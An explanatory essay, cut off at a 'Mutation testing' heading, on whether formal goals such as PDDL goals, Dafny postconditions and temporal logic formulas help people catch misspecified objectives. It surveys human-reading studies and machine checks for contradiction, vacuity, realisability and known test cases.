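# Do explicitly represented goals make misspecification easier or harder to catch?

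## What a written-out goal is and where it can be wrong

An explicit goal is an objective written in a formal language, such as a list of facts that must be true at the end of a plan, or a condition that a program's output must meet. Either the system pursuing the goal reads it directly, or a separate program uses it to accept or reject what the system produces. Automated planners and tools that prove software correct have worked this way for decades. More recently, developers have combined these tools with language models. The model translates an English request into a formal goal, which the planner or proof tool then uses.

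A goal is misspecified when, as written or as evaluated, it doesn't match what its author wanted. Researchers disagree about whether expressing the goal in symbols makes the mismatch easier to find.

One side points out that people can read a formal goal, test it and prove things about it. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that AI-written software will become reliable only if someone turns users' wishes into specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must achieve and under what conditions. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4 because they want any repeated number removed entirely. A person can read the English request many times without noticing that it is ambiguous, but anyone who writes it in symbols has to choose one meaning.

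The other side argues that symbols are only as reliable as their connection to the world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* observes that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, a prover would need better data about starting conditions than anyone is likely to have. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection to guaranteed safe AI, the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to prove that a system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. On this view, the proof has "just moved" the problem, because someone must still show that the model fits the world.

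The two camps are closer than this suggests. Lahiri also says that only the user can tell whether a specification is right, so neither camp thinks a proof shows that the goal it starts from is right. They disagree about whether the remaining errors are easier to find than the ones a reviewer would face with no written goal. The answer depends a good deal on where the errors are.

### Planning goals, postconditions and temporal formulas

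One common format for a written-out goal comes from classical planning. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition. It starts with a finite set L of propositions, each of which can be true or false. A state s is the set of propositions true at one moment. An action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true for the action to be possible, a set add(a) of propositions it makes true and a set del(a) of propositions it makes false. Taking a in state s leads to the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A planning problem adds a starting state and a set g of goal propositions. A goal state is any state in which all of g is true, and a plan is a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to a goal state.

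A small planning problem might have two propositions, *door-open* and *inside*, and one action, *enter*, with precondition *door-open* and effect *inside*. If the door starts open and the goal is *inside*, the plan is to enter, which leaves the door open. The goal doesn't mention the door, and any proposition a goal leaves out may end up true or false.

Planners usually take problems written in PDDL, the standard language for describing them. One file, the domain, describes the possible actions, and another describes the starting state and the goal.

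For programs, the corresponding format is a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. A method that withdraws money might have the precondition that the balance is at least the amount requested, and the postcondition that the new balance equals the old one minus that amount. If a caller breaks the precondition, the postcondition is not guaranteed. *DafnyCert* (2026) explains that in the language Dafny, the developer writes these conditions after the words `requires` and `ensures`, and an automatic solver checks that the code meets them.

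A temporal logic formula constrains a whole run of a system, not just its end. "Always p" holds if p is true in every state of the run, and "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one state from now on. A robot carrying a parcel might be given the goal "always not *collision*, and eventually *delivered*". The robot can satisfy this formula by delivering the parcel and then taking it away again, because *delivered* has to be true in only one state. An author who wants the parcel to stay there must write "eventually always *delivered*". A conditional formula can also be vacuous, which means that it holds for a trivial reason. For example, "always, if someone presses the button, the doors eventually open" is true of a lift whose button nobody ever presses.

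### Three blocks

Planning researchers have long used toy blocks as an example, and three blocks are enough to show what a written-out goal gives a reviewer. Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C, and a table with room for all of them. Following *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, let On(x, y) mean that block x sits directly on y, where y is another block or the table, and let Clear(x) mean that no block sits on x. This gives 12 propositions, which can be assigned true or false in 4,096 ways. Only 13 of these assignments are physically possible, a count that *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) also reports. All three blocks can be on the table (one arrangement), two can form a stack with the third beside it (six), or all three can form a tower (six).

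Let the goal be On(A, B). Its goal set has three members:

- A on B, with C beside them on the table
- a tower with A on B and B on C
- a tower with C on A and A on B

Now suppose the user also wanted C alone on the table but never wrote that down. The two towers are then errors. A reviewer can find both by listing the goal set before any planner runs, and can test a fix the same way. Adding On(C, Table) removes the tower with C on top but keeps the one with C underneath. Adding Clear(C) removes the tower with C underneath but keeps the one with C on top, so the goal needs both conditions.

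A user who instead ran the planner a few times could easily conclude that the goal was right. Suppose the planner moves one block at a time and always returns a plan with the fewest moves. If all three blocks start on the table, it puts A on B and stops, which gives the user the right arrangement even though the goal is wrong. If B starts on C with A beside them, it also puts A on B, which makes an unwanted tower. Of the 13 possible starting arrangements, there are 8 in which every shortest plan ends as the user wished, 3 in which every shortest plan ends in an unwanted tower, and 2 in which some shortest plans end each way.

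Listing every arrangement is practical only for small problems. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, so a reviewer has to reason about the formula or have a machine search them.

### Where an error can sit

An error can enter at seven points between what a person wants and what a machine does: the wish, its wording, the formal goal, the meaning of the symbols, the model of the world, the solver and the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces much the same steps for collections of mathematics problems used to test AI provers, and locates most defects in the translation from ordinary language into the formal statement.

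The user's **wish** may be for something they will regret, or they may not have decided yet what they want. Someone who asks for block A on block B might have no view about block C until they see it on top of the pile. At this stage there is no document to compare the goal with, and formal methods are of little help.

The wording of a goal can be incomplete, as when "Put A on B" leaves out C, or ambiguous, as when "remove duplicates" has two readings. It can also be plainly false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an exercise about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy whose printed solution swaps two variables. The formal version repeats the swap, so a reviewer who compared the two texts on that point would find that they agree.

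A formal goal can be wrong even when the wording is right, because the formula may not match the wording. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a Dafny contract for a method that should remove the front element of an array. The postcondition requires the result to equal the array without its last element, so Dafny accepts code that removes the back element instead. The paper's other example is a sorting specification that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification. This is specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the stated goal while defeating its purpose, and even a simple program can do it.

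A formula can look right to an expert and still be wrong because a symbol in it has an unexpected definition. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example in Lean, a language for mathematics and programs in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof step. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The post's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement trivial to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds and doesn't expose the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem whose hypotheses included a minimality condition that nothing could satisfy, so the theorem was vacuous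 and had a trivial proof.

The definitions can also be very long. According to Xena, one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. In a robot, the meaning of On(A, B) may come from a labelling function, which is often trained and decides from camera images whether the symbol is true.

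The error can be in the model of the world that the goal relies on. A planner's only information about actions comes from the domain file. If that file allows any block to rest on any other, but B is actually a ball, a plan to put A on B is valid according to the file, but A will roll off. Preconditions are also part of this model, so a proof about the withdrawal method applies only to callers that check the balance first.

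The **solver** is the planner, prover or language model that looks for an answer. It may return a plan that doesn't reach the goal, which a plan checker is designed to catch. It may also report that no plan exists when one does. A plan checker can't catch that error because it has no plan to check.

**The checker.** Checkers are programs and have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its maintainers had just fixed. Lean's developers repaired the kernel within days. By October they were shipping four additional checkers with Lean, including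 nanoda, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Another of the four, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent if set theory is. A third, con-ron, translates con-leche into a different programming language to guard against compiler faults. Checker errors are alarming, but of the seven places this is probably the one that engineers have defended best.

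### What a checker certifies

A checker tests whether a candidate answer meets a formal statement. If it works properly, a pass shows only that the answer meets the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this point about Lean, which can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. The same holds for plans. Zuo and colleagues object to judging a language model's PDDL by whether a planner can solve it, because the model can write a solvable problem that has nothing to do with the request.

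The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, shows how reviewers can check what a statement means separately from whether its proof is correct. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) begins with the statement, which was already in the standard library and which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched the library's statement, and several checkers went through the proof. People had to judge the meaning of only the statement and the definitions under it, because programs could check the rest.

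In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from section 5. A reader who knew only that the code had passed would greatly overestimate how much had been checked.

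### Reading the goal and training on it

A planner reads its goal from a problem file each time it runs. If someone changes On(A, B) to On(A, C) in that file, the next run searches for a plan that achieves On(A, C). A reviewer who reads the file knows what the planner is searching for.

Engineers can also use the same formula as a reward. During training, a program evaluates the formula at the end of each attempt and gives a point if it is true, and the training procedure adjusts a neural network towards behaviour that earned points. Afterwards the network runs without the formula. Editing the formula then has no effect until somebody retrains the network, and reading it shows what the trainers rewarded, which may differ from any goal the network has learned.

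Many systems fall in between. For example, a language model writes a program, and Dafny's verifier rejects the program if it fails the postcondition. Nobody can read the model's aims from the postcondition, but it determines which programs the verifier accepts, so the system has an explicit goal in the sense that matters to a reviewer.

### When an error counts as caught

Reviewers can catch a wrong goal at three quite different times, and it would be misleading to count them as equal successes.

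The best time to catch a misspecified goal is before the system is used, and a written goal makes this possible by giving reviewers something to examine. The reviewer of the three blocks did this by listing the goal set.

Failing that, a user may notice the mistake in the output, by reading the plan and seeing a tower or by running the program and getting a strange answer. Lahiri compares tests, which cover finitely many inputs, with runtime checks, which cover each execution as it happens, and proofs, which cover all possible inputs. But if the expected results all come from the specification, a wrong specification passes every check, so the expected answer has to come from another source. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such a case in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. One routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for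 the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. The prover had discharged every proof obligation, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only tests for the larger versions, with answers known in advance, exposed the mistake.

The remaining possibility is that nobody notices until the harm is done. If the FrodoKEM developers had tested only the smallest version, the first sign of trouble would presumably have been a failed key exchange with someone else's software.

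## How well people spot errors by reading a formal goal

The simplest way to check a written-out goal is to have someone read it before the system runs. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested students, programmers and specialists in logic on this kind of reading, and most of the results are discouraging. Advocates of explicit goals still often assume that it works, at least for people who know the notation.

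### A test with a game of capture the flag

The experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) comes closest to what a reviewer does. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which describes quantities such as position and puts time limits on "always" and "eventually". A typical condition might require a robot's x-coordinate to stay below 5 from step 0 to step 10.

Each of the 62 participants saw a small grid with the starting positions of a blue team and, in some cases, of red opponents who never moved. A specification next to the grid limited where the blue players could be and when. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plan could meet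 it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases picked at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence after each one. Everyone practised first, with feedback, and earned money for correct answers.

On average, the participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

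The participants did lean towards that answer. On valid specifications they were right more often than wrong, and the effect was large (a Cohen's d of 0.82, or a gap of 0.82 standard deviations). On specifications that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones a review is supposed to catch, they were wrong more often than right, and the effect was even larger (1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That shortcut gives the right answer when the specification is valid, but a specification that allows a loss may also allow many wins.

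Expertise helped only a little. The rank correlation between familiarity with formal methods and score was 0.279, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A team therefore probably learns very little by asking its expert how sure they are.

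The researchers had expected presentation to matter. They showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line and nested conditions indented, and some as decision trees. Participants said they preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ detectably between formats. Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle, since the English version had none. Length and depth of nesting had no detectable effect either, but that result is weaker because every specification was short (17 to 49 symbols) and errors did rise slightly with complexity.

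Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited social science in support of their approach, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. The claim is still common. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of programs that learn temporal formulas from examples, lists interpretability as one of the logic's two main benefits.

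### What readers get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the kinds of mistakes people make, which a low score doesn't show. They used linear temporal logic, which has "always" and "eventually" but no time limits. Two of them had watched a roboticist make an error while introducing the logic at a research talk, and nobody in the audience had noticed.

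First, 90 students wrote questions and answered one another's. Another 57 students, 29 researchers with some experience of the logic, and 11 students who reasoned aloud then took a survey built from the questions that produced the most disagreement. Most formulas described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students reasoning aloud |
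|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, but even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas had only a handful of operators.

One of them was `Red => after(after(after(Red)))`, where `after(p)` means that p is true in the next state and the arrow means "if … then". The formula has no "always" in front of it, so it only requires that if the red light is on at step 0, it is on at step 3. Four researchers and four of the 11 students took it to mean that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three steps later. The following run satisfies only one of the two readings.

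| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | off | on | off | off | off |

The run satisfies the formula, because the light is on at steps 0 and 3. But it breaks the rule that readers mistook the formula for, because the light is on at step 3 and off at step 6.

This mistake is dangerous in review because the reviewer believes the goal requires more than it does. Suppose a nurse should arrive three steps after any alarm, and someone writes `Alarm => after(after(after(Nurse)))`. A reviewer who assumes an unwritten "always" will approve the formula, and the system may then ignore every alarm except one at the start.

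Other misreadings make a goal seem more permissive than it is. In this logic, "wait until called" requires that somebody eventually calls, so a robot that waits forever because nobody calls has failed. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, thought that waiting forever satisfied the goal.

People writing formulas often treated "eventually" as if it meant "the first time". When asked to state that the red light is on in exactly one state, several people, including formal methods researchers, wrote `eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`. A light that goes on, off, on again and then off for good satisfies this formula, because "eventually" can refer to the last time the light is on. A correct version is `(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))`.

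The survey also asked people whether a given run satisfied a given formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found signs of the same approval bias, since people had more trouble recognising a run that broke a formula than one that satisfied it.

Much of this could have been predicted from earlier work on Z, a specification language built on set theory and logic. For *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, in the late 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who had training in logic and, on average, more than four years' experience with Z. One task gave the rule that a nuclear reactor's status report is not "OK" if the coolant is above its maximum temperature. Participants learned that the report was not "OK" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the report might have another cause, but a reader could easily conclude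 that the coolant was too hot.

In the experiment on if-then rules, participants answered 79% of questions correctly when the rules were about colours and shapes, and 90% when they were about realistic systems. Almost everyone (98%) could apply a rule forwards, but up to 45% of participants drew the invalid conclusion on some versions of the backwards inference in the reactor task. Participants with more years of experience with Z were more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), which is more encouraging than what Siu and colleagues found.

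Readers also tended to make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer review can miss errors like this. A second reader adds little protection if they are likely to make the same mistake as the first.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave questions about Z to 25 students near the end of a course on specification. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 83% about a single if-then rule, but only 66% when one rule was nested inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose descriptions were incomplete, including one whose precondition left some situations uncovered. The same sort of omission let unwanted towers satisfy the three-block goal, and it is hard to spot because readers have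 to notice a condition that isn't written down.

### Were the tests too hard?

People can read formulas better than the 45% suggests. The task set by Siu and colleagues may have been unusually difficult, since participants had to reason about every plan that a specification allowed. People do better when they only have to compare one formula with one run, as in the survey by Greenman and colleagues. But that doesn't show they can safely approve a formula as a goal, because a planner may return any plan that meets the goal, and a reviewer who approves it is approving all of those plans.

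If the difficulty is imagining the plans, drawing some might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people in a follow-up also titled *STL*. The blue player now had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group only read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw three winning plans that met the specification before calling it valid, or one losing plan that met it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

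| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so participants spent about twice as long for no clear gain. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't an improvement on the earlier 45% either, because guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so approval bias may depend on how the reviewer's task is set up.

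The drawings help to explain the disappointing result. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were *more* likely to have drawn plans that met it. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but they approved the specification after drawing some winning plans, and three winning plans don't rule out another that meets the specification and loses.

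Many participants in both studies were also novices, which is a fair criticism. In the follow-up, only seven people rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5. The trained Z users did much better, but they judged single inferences rather than whole specifications. Siu and colleagues add that even experts rarely practise this kind of checking, and that auditors, who look for broken rules all day, might be a better model. Nobody has yet tested auditors, so the evidence shows at most that general training in formal methods helps somewhat and doesn't make people's confidence more reliable.

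The wording of the specifications may matter more. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote theirs in grid coordinates. They note that a specification could instead have said that the distance to the target is eventually zero and the distance to any opponent always exceeds two, which almost anyone could check. People who write specifications in practice can choose such vocabulary. But then somebody has to confirm that "distance" and "opponent" mean what they appear to mean, and in a robot their meaning may depend on a trained detector.

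### Postconditions and machine-written specifications

Reviewers increasingly face specifications that a language model wrote. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that its 86 participants were poor and overconfident judges of whether postconditions correctly described short functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, and the researchers varied the quality of the accompanying English comment. This setting is much closer to ordinary programming than a capture-the-flag grid, so the pessimistic results are not limited to temporal logic.

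Some studies look more favourable but don't measure how well readers spot errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. If readers tend to approve what they read, those ratings are weak evidence that the specifications were correct. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that language models had derived from food-safety law, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. So people will object when asked for comments, but the count doesn't show how many real errors they missed.

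The best result for human review comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which people reviewed 300 formal programming problems and found 21 of the 22 that were confirmed to contain errors. In a separate count of 14 specification errors, nine were found only by review, after a theorem prover had proved a theorem about the wrong statement.

Still, the 21 out of 22 covers only errors that somebody found, not those that everyone missed. The other count allows a rough correction. Attempts at proof exposed five of the 14 specification errors, and review had caught three of those five. If those five were typical, the reviewers caught about 60% of all errors rather than 95%. Five errors are far too few for a firm estimate, but they give some reason to suspect that 95% is too high.

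Accuracy at this level also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 7 goals in 100 are wrong, about the rate in *AuXSpec*, and that a reviewer is 65% accurate on both right and wrong goals. On average, the reviewer will catch between four and five of the wrong goals and mistakenly flag about 33 of the 93 correct ones.

### What to do besides reading

Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can make some misreadings less likely. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and applied it to the rule "if the missile is not at its target, the report is a miss". A reader who knows that the report is a hit must reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at its target. The model predicts that a novice reading the rule in abstract letters will fail to draw this conclusion about 40% of the time. With the equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the missile is at its target",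 the predicted failure rate is 3%. The model explains only 18% of the variation, but rewriting a rule takes almost no effort.

People can also avoid writing common formulas from scratch by using specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas for recurring requirements with explanations of when to use them. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* describes how Dwyer and colleagues collected more than 500 temporal properties and found that over 90% fitted one of their patterns. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues derived 22 patterns for mobile robots from 245 published requirements, and could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications with them.

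One of their examples is a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write `eventually(kitchen and eventually(office))`. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this, even though it went to the office first. The corrected version adds `(not office) until kitchen`. An engineer who uses a tested pattern doesn't have to rediscover that fix. But the figures for both collections measure how many requirements the patterns cover, not whether people who use them make fewer mistakes. A reviewer still has to check that the author picked the right pattern.

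The most promising change reviewers can make is to judge behaviours instead of formulas. Before looking at the goal, a reviewer can write down a few short runs and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. A program then evaluates the formula on every run and reports any disagreement. In the kitchen example, a reviewer who marked office–kitchen–office as unacceptable would learn that the formula accepts it, without having to work out what one "eventually" inside another means. This is a sensible division of work because programs evaluate formulas reliably but can't determine what people wanted.

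Reviewers test only the runs they think of, but software can suggest others. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalises dangerous traffic situations, used a tool called STL Debugger to generate example behaviours for a formula. The team found the tool useful despite their own training in logic, though they didn't measure how many errors it caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers runs that only just satisfy a specification, since those are likely to include the awkward cases. Programs can also test the formula itself, for example by checking whether it is vacuous or whether small changes to it make any difference.

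A language model can help decide which goals deserve this attention. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models are useful for flagging suspect specifications but too unreliable to make the final decision.

The instructions to the reviewer probably matter as well. Siu and colleagues propose asking reviewers which of several specifications is right, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown. Another option, which hasn't been tested, is to let reviewers approve a goal only after a serious search for a run that satisfies it but defeats its purpose. One participant in the follow-up study had already used this approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant only had to check whether it could miss the deadline.

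## Testing a specification by machine before anything runs on it

Programs can find some errors that readers miss by showing that a specification contradicts itself, holds for a trivial reason, or accepts an absurd result. The order of the checks matters because a contradiction found late can make every earlier pass meaningless.

### Contradictions

A consistency check uses a solver to determine whether anything satisfies the formula. Suppose the goal for the three blocks is On(A, B) and On(B, A). None of the 13 possible arrangements satisfies it, but 1,024 of the 4,096 ways of assigning true and false to the statements about the blocks do. A solver will therefore find the contradiction only if it is given the rules about blocks as well as the goal.

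The effect of a contradiction in a program's specification depends on where it is. *DafnyCert* defines four kinds of specification by which inputs the precondition allows and which outputs the postcondition accepts for each input.

| Kind | Definition | Which programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | No input is allowed | All of them |
| Infeasible | Some allowed input has no acceptable output | None |
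| Weak | Some allowed input has several acceptable outputs | Programs that behave differently |
| Strong | There are allowed inputs, and each has exactly one acceptable output | Only programs that give the same outputs |

An infeasible specification makes the proof fail, though the developer may waste time looking for the fault in the code. A vacuous specification is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. To detect vacuous specifications, *DafnyCert* adds the line `assert false` to a test method. Dafny should be able to prove that line only if its assumptions contradict each other. If Dafny can't prove it, the precondition may still be impossible to meet, because solvers sometimes stop before finding a contradiction. Finding one input that meets the precondition rules this out.

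These contradictions can look harmless. The vacuous theorem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found was about an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N letters. The Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period, where the author should have written "positive natural number". Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. Since 0 is below N, no word meets the condition.

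A consistency check finds nothing wrong with a specification that demands too little. The empty goal is perfectly consistent.

### Vacuity

Like the rule about the lift button, "every request is eventually granted" is consistent but can hold vacuously. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman point out in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* that a system where nobody ever sends a request satisfies it, even if the only reason is that an engineer forgot to connect the input for requests.

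The formula itself is fine here, so a vacuity check must also examine the system or a recorded run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple method. For the rule that any request between times 0 and 5 must receive an acknowledgement within 10 time units, the tool builds a second formula, which states that no request occurs in that interval. A run that satisfies the second formula satisfies the rule only vacuously, as when its only request comes at time 7. Someone skimming the log would see a request and a pass, and could easily think the run had tested the rule.

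Engineers have known about this problem since at least 1994, when Beatty and Bryant called it "antecedent failure", according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). It can still go unnoticed. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that one of its deployed smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain) let users spend the same funds twice. The contract had a machine-checked proof and people had inspected its specification, but part of the specification was vacuous.

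A rule can hold non-vacuously and still be too loose. Chockler and colleagues discuss a further test, coverage, which changes one part of the system and checks whether the specification then fails. Suppose a run has one request followed by two grants. Removing either grant leaves the rule satisfied, so the specification covers neither. A person has to decide whether the author wanted exactly one grant per request and never wrote that down, or an engineer deliberately added the second grant as a backup.

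### Realisability

A consistent specification may still be impossible to guarantee, because the system doesn't control everything that happens. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the example of an arbiter, a controller that shares one resource between two processes. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, and it must never grant one while an outside access signal is off. It can follow both rules if the signal is always on, so the specification is consistent. But if a process makes a request and the signal then stays off forever, the arbiter has to break one of the rules.

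Realisability checkers treat this as a game in which the system chooses outputs and the environment chooses inputs. The specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Otherwise, the tool can return the environment's winning strategy or a smallest set of conflicting rules. For the arbiter, it would report that the access rule conflicts with the promise to process 1, and separately with the promise to process 2.

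The author can then weaken the requirements or add an assumption, such as that the signal always comes on again eventually. This assumption makes the specification realisable, but the controller is no longer guaranteed to meet the requirements if the signal fails for good. Some assumptions also let a controller satisfy the specification by making the assumptions false. Classical planning has no opponent, so the check is only whether a plan exists.

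Realisability checks don't detect loose goals. The survey's second arbiter must never give two grants at once and must eventually grant every request. One solution alternates grants between the processes forever, regardless of the requests. To rule this out, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing "if" with "if and only if". For process 1, this gives □(r₁ ↔ ◇g₁), which means that at every step, process 1 is making a request if and only if it will receive a grant at that step or later.

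That repair doesn't work. Suppose process 1 makes no request at step 0 but one at step 1. The rule at step 0 forbids any grant to process 1 from that point on, while the rule at step 1 requires one, so no arbiter can satisfy both. A realisability check would reject the formula, but a consistency check would pass it, because the formula holds when process 1 makes a request at every step and always receives a grant. A better rule would forbid a grant unless a request is waiting. This mistake is easy to make, so it is worth running a realisability check even on formulas written by specialists.

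### Known cases

The most direct way to find a loose specification is to test it on examples with known answers. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, OSDI 2024) does this with small proofs about particular inputs and outputs. One example is the familiar sorting specification that requires only ordered output. For the input 42, 1, 500, the specification should reject the output 42, 500 because the 1 is missing, but Dafny can't prove that it does. The tester then asks Dafny to prove that the specification accepts this output. That proof succeeds, which gives the tester a definite counterexample.

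The fix is to require the output to have the same elements as the input, but that could mean the same set, which ignores repeats, or the same multiset, which counts them. The table shows the results for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | Ordered only | Ordered, same set | Ordered, same multiset | Ordered, identical to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
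| 1, 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3, 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Only the multiset version is right. A tester who tried just the empty list would approve both the set version and the last version, which no program can meet unless its input is already sorted. So the tester needs some cases that must pass and others that must fail. Goldweber and colleagues found the same when they ran 21 such proofs on ten faulty sorting specifications. Together the proofs caught every fault, but the cases that should fail missed some faults and the cases that should pass missed others.

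Those faults were artificial. A more impressive result came from QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree even if some are malicious. Its specification describes what a malicious computer can do. In one test case, such a computer copied signatures out of a message it had received and sent them on, which any real attacker could do but the specification didn't allow. Another test case showed the opposite mistake. The specification let the attacker use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The protocol's safety proof had succeeded only because the errors hid each other. When the researchers corrected the first mistake, the proof failed, and they constructed an attack that violated the safety property.

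Researchers now routinely filter machine-written specifications by checking them against known cases. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software bugs and prove the fixes correct, required each specification to reject the code from before the fix and accept the fix the project adopted. The specifications reject all 1,709 faulty versions, but this was a condition of release, so the result doesn't show how often first drafts were wrong. *SpecRL* (2026) asks a language model for plausible wrong outputs, such as answers that are off by one, and scores a specification by the share it rejects. It counts an output as wrong if it differs from what the existing program returns, so a bug in that program can lower a correct specification's score.

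A tool can also derive cases from the specification itself. *DSpec2Test* (Pinto, Faria and colleagues, 2026) splits a Dafny specification into the separate situations it covers and uses a solver to produce an example of each, before anyone has written the program. One specification in the paper is for a method that looks up position x in a list. The method must return −1 if x is negative, 1 if x is past the end, and otherwise the item at x. A reviewer who reads the three examples might notice that 1 could also be an item in the list, so a caller couldn't tell a real answer from an error.

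Pinto and colleagues measured whether the generated tests catch faulty programs, not whether reviewers notice mistakes in the specification. The tests caught 93.9% of 131 faulty programs, compared with 82.4% for Dafny's existing test generator. If the specification were wrong, a program that did what its user wanted would fail these tests. The solver also tends to produce uninformative examples. For a method that finds the last occurrence of a number, it produced a list with only one item, where the first occurrence is also the last. Telling them apart requires a list that repeats the number, such as 5, 5, 6.

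### Mutation testing

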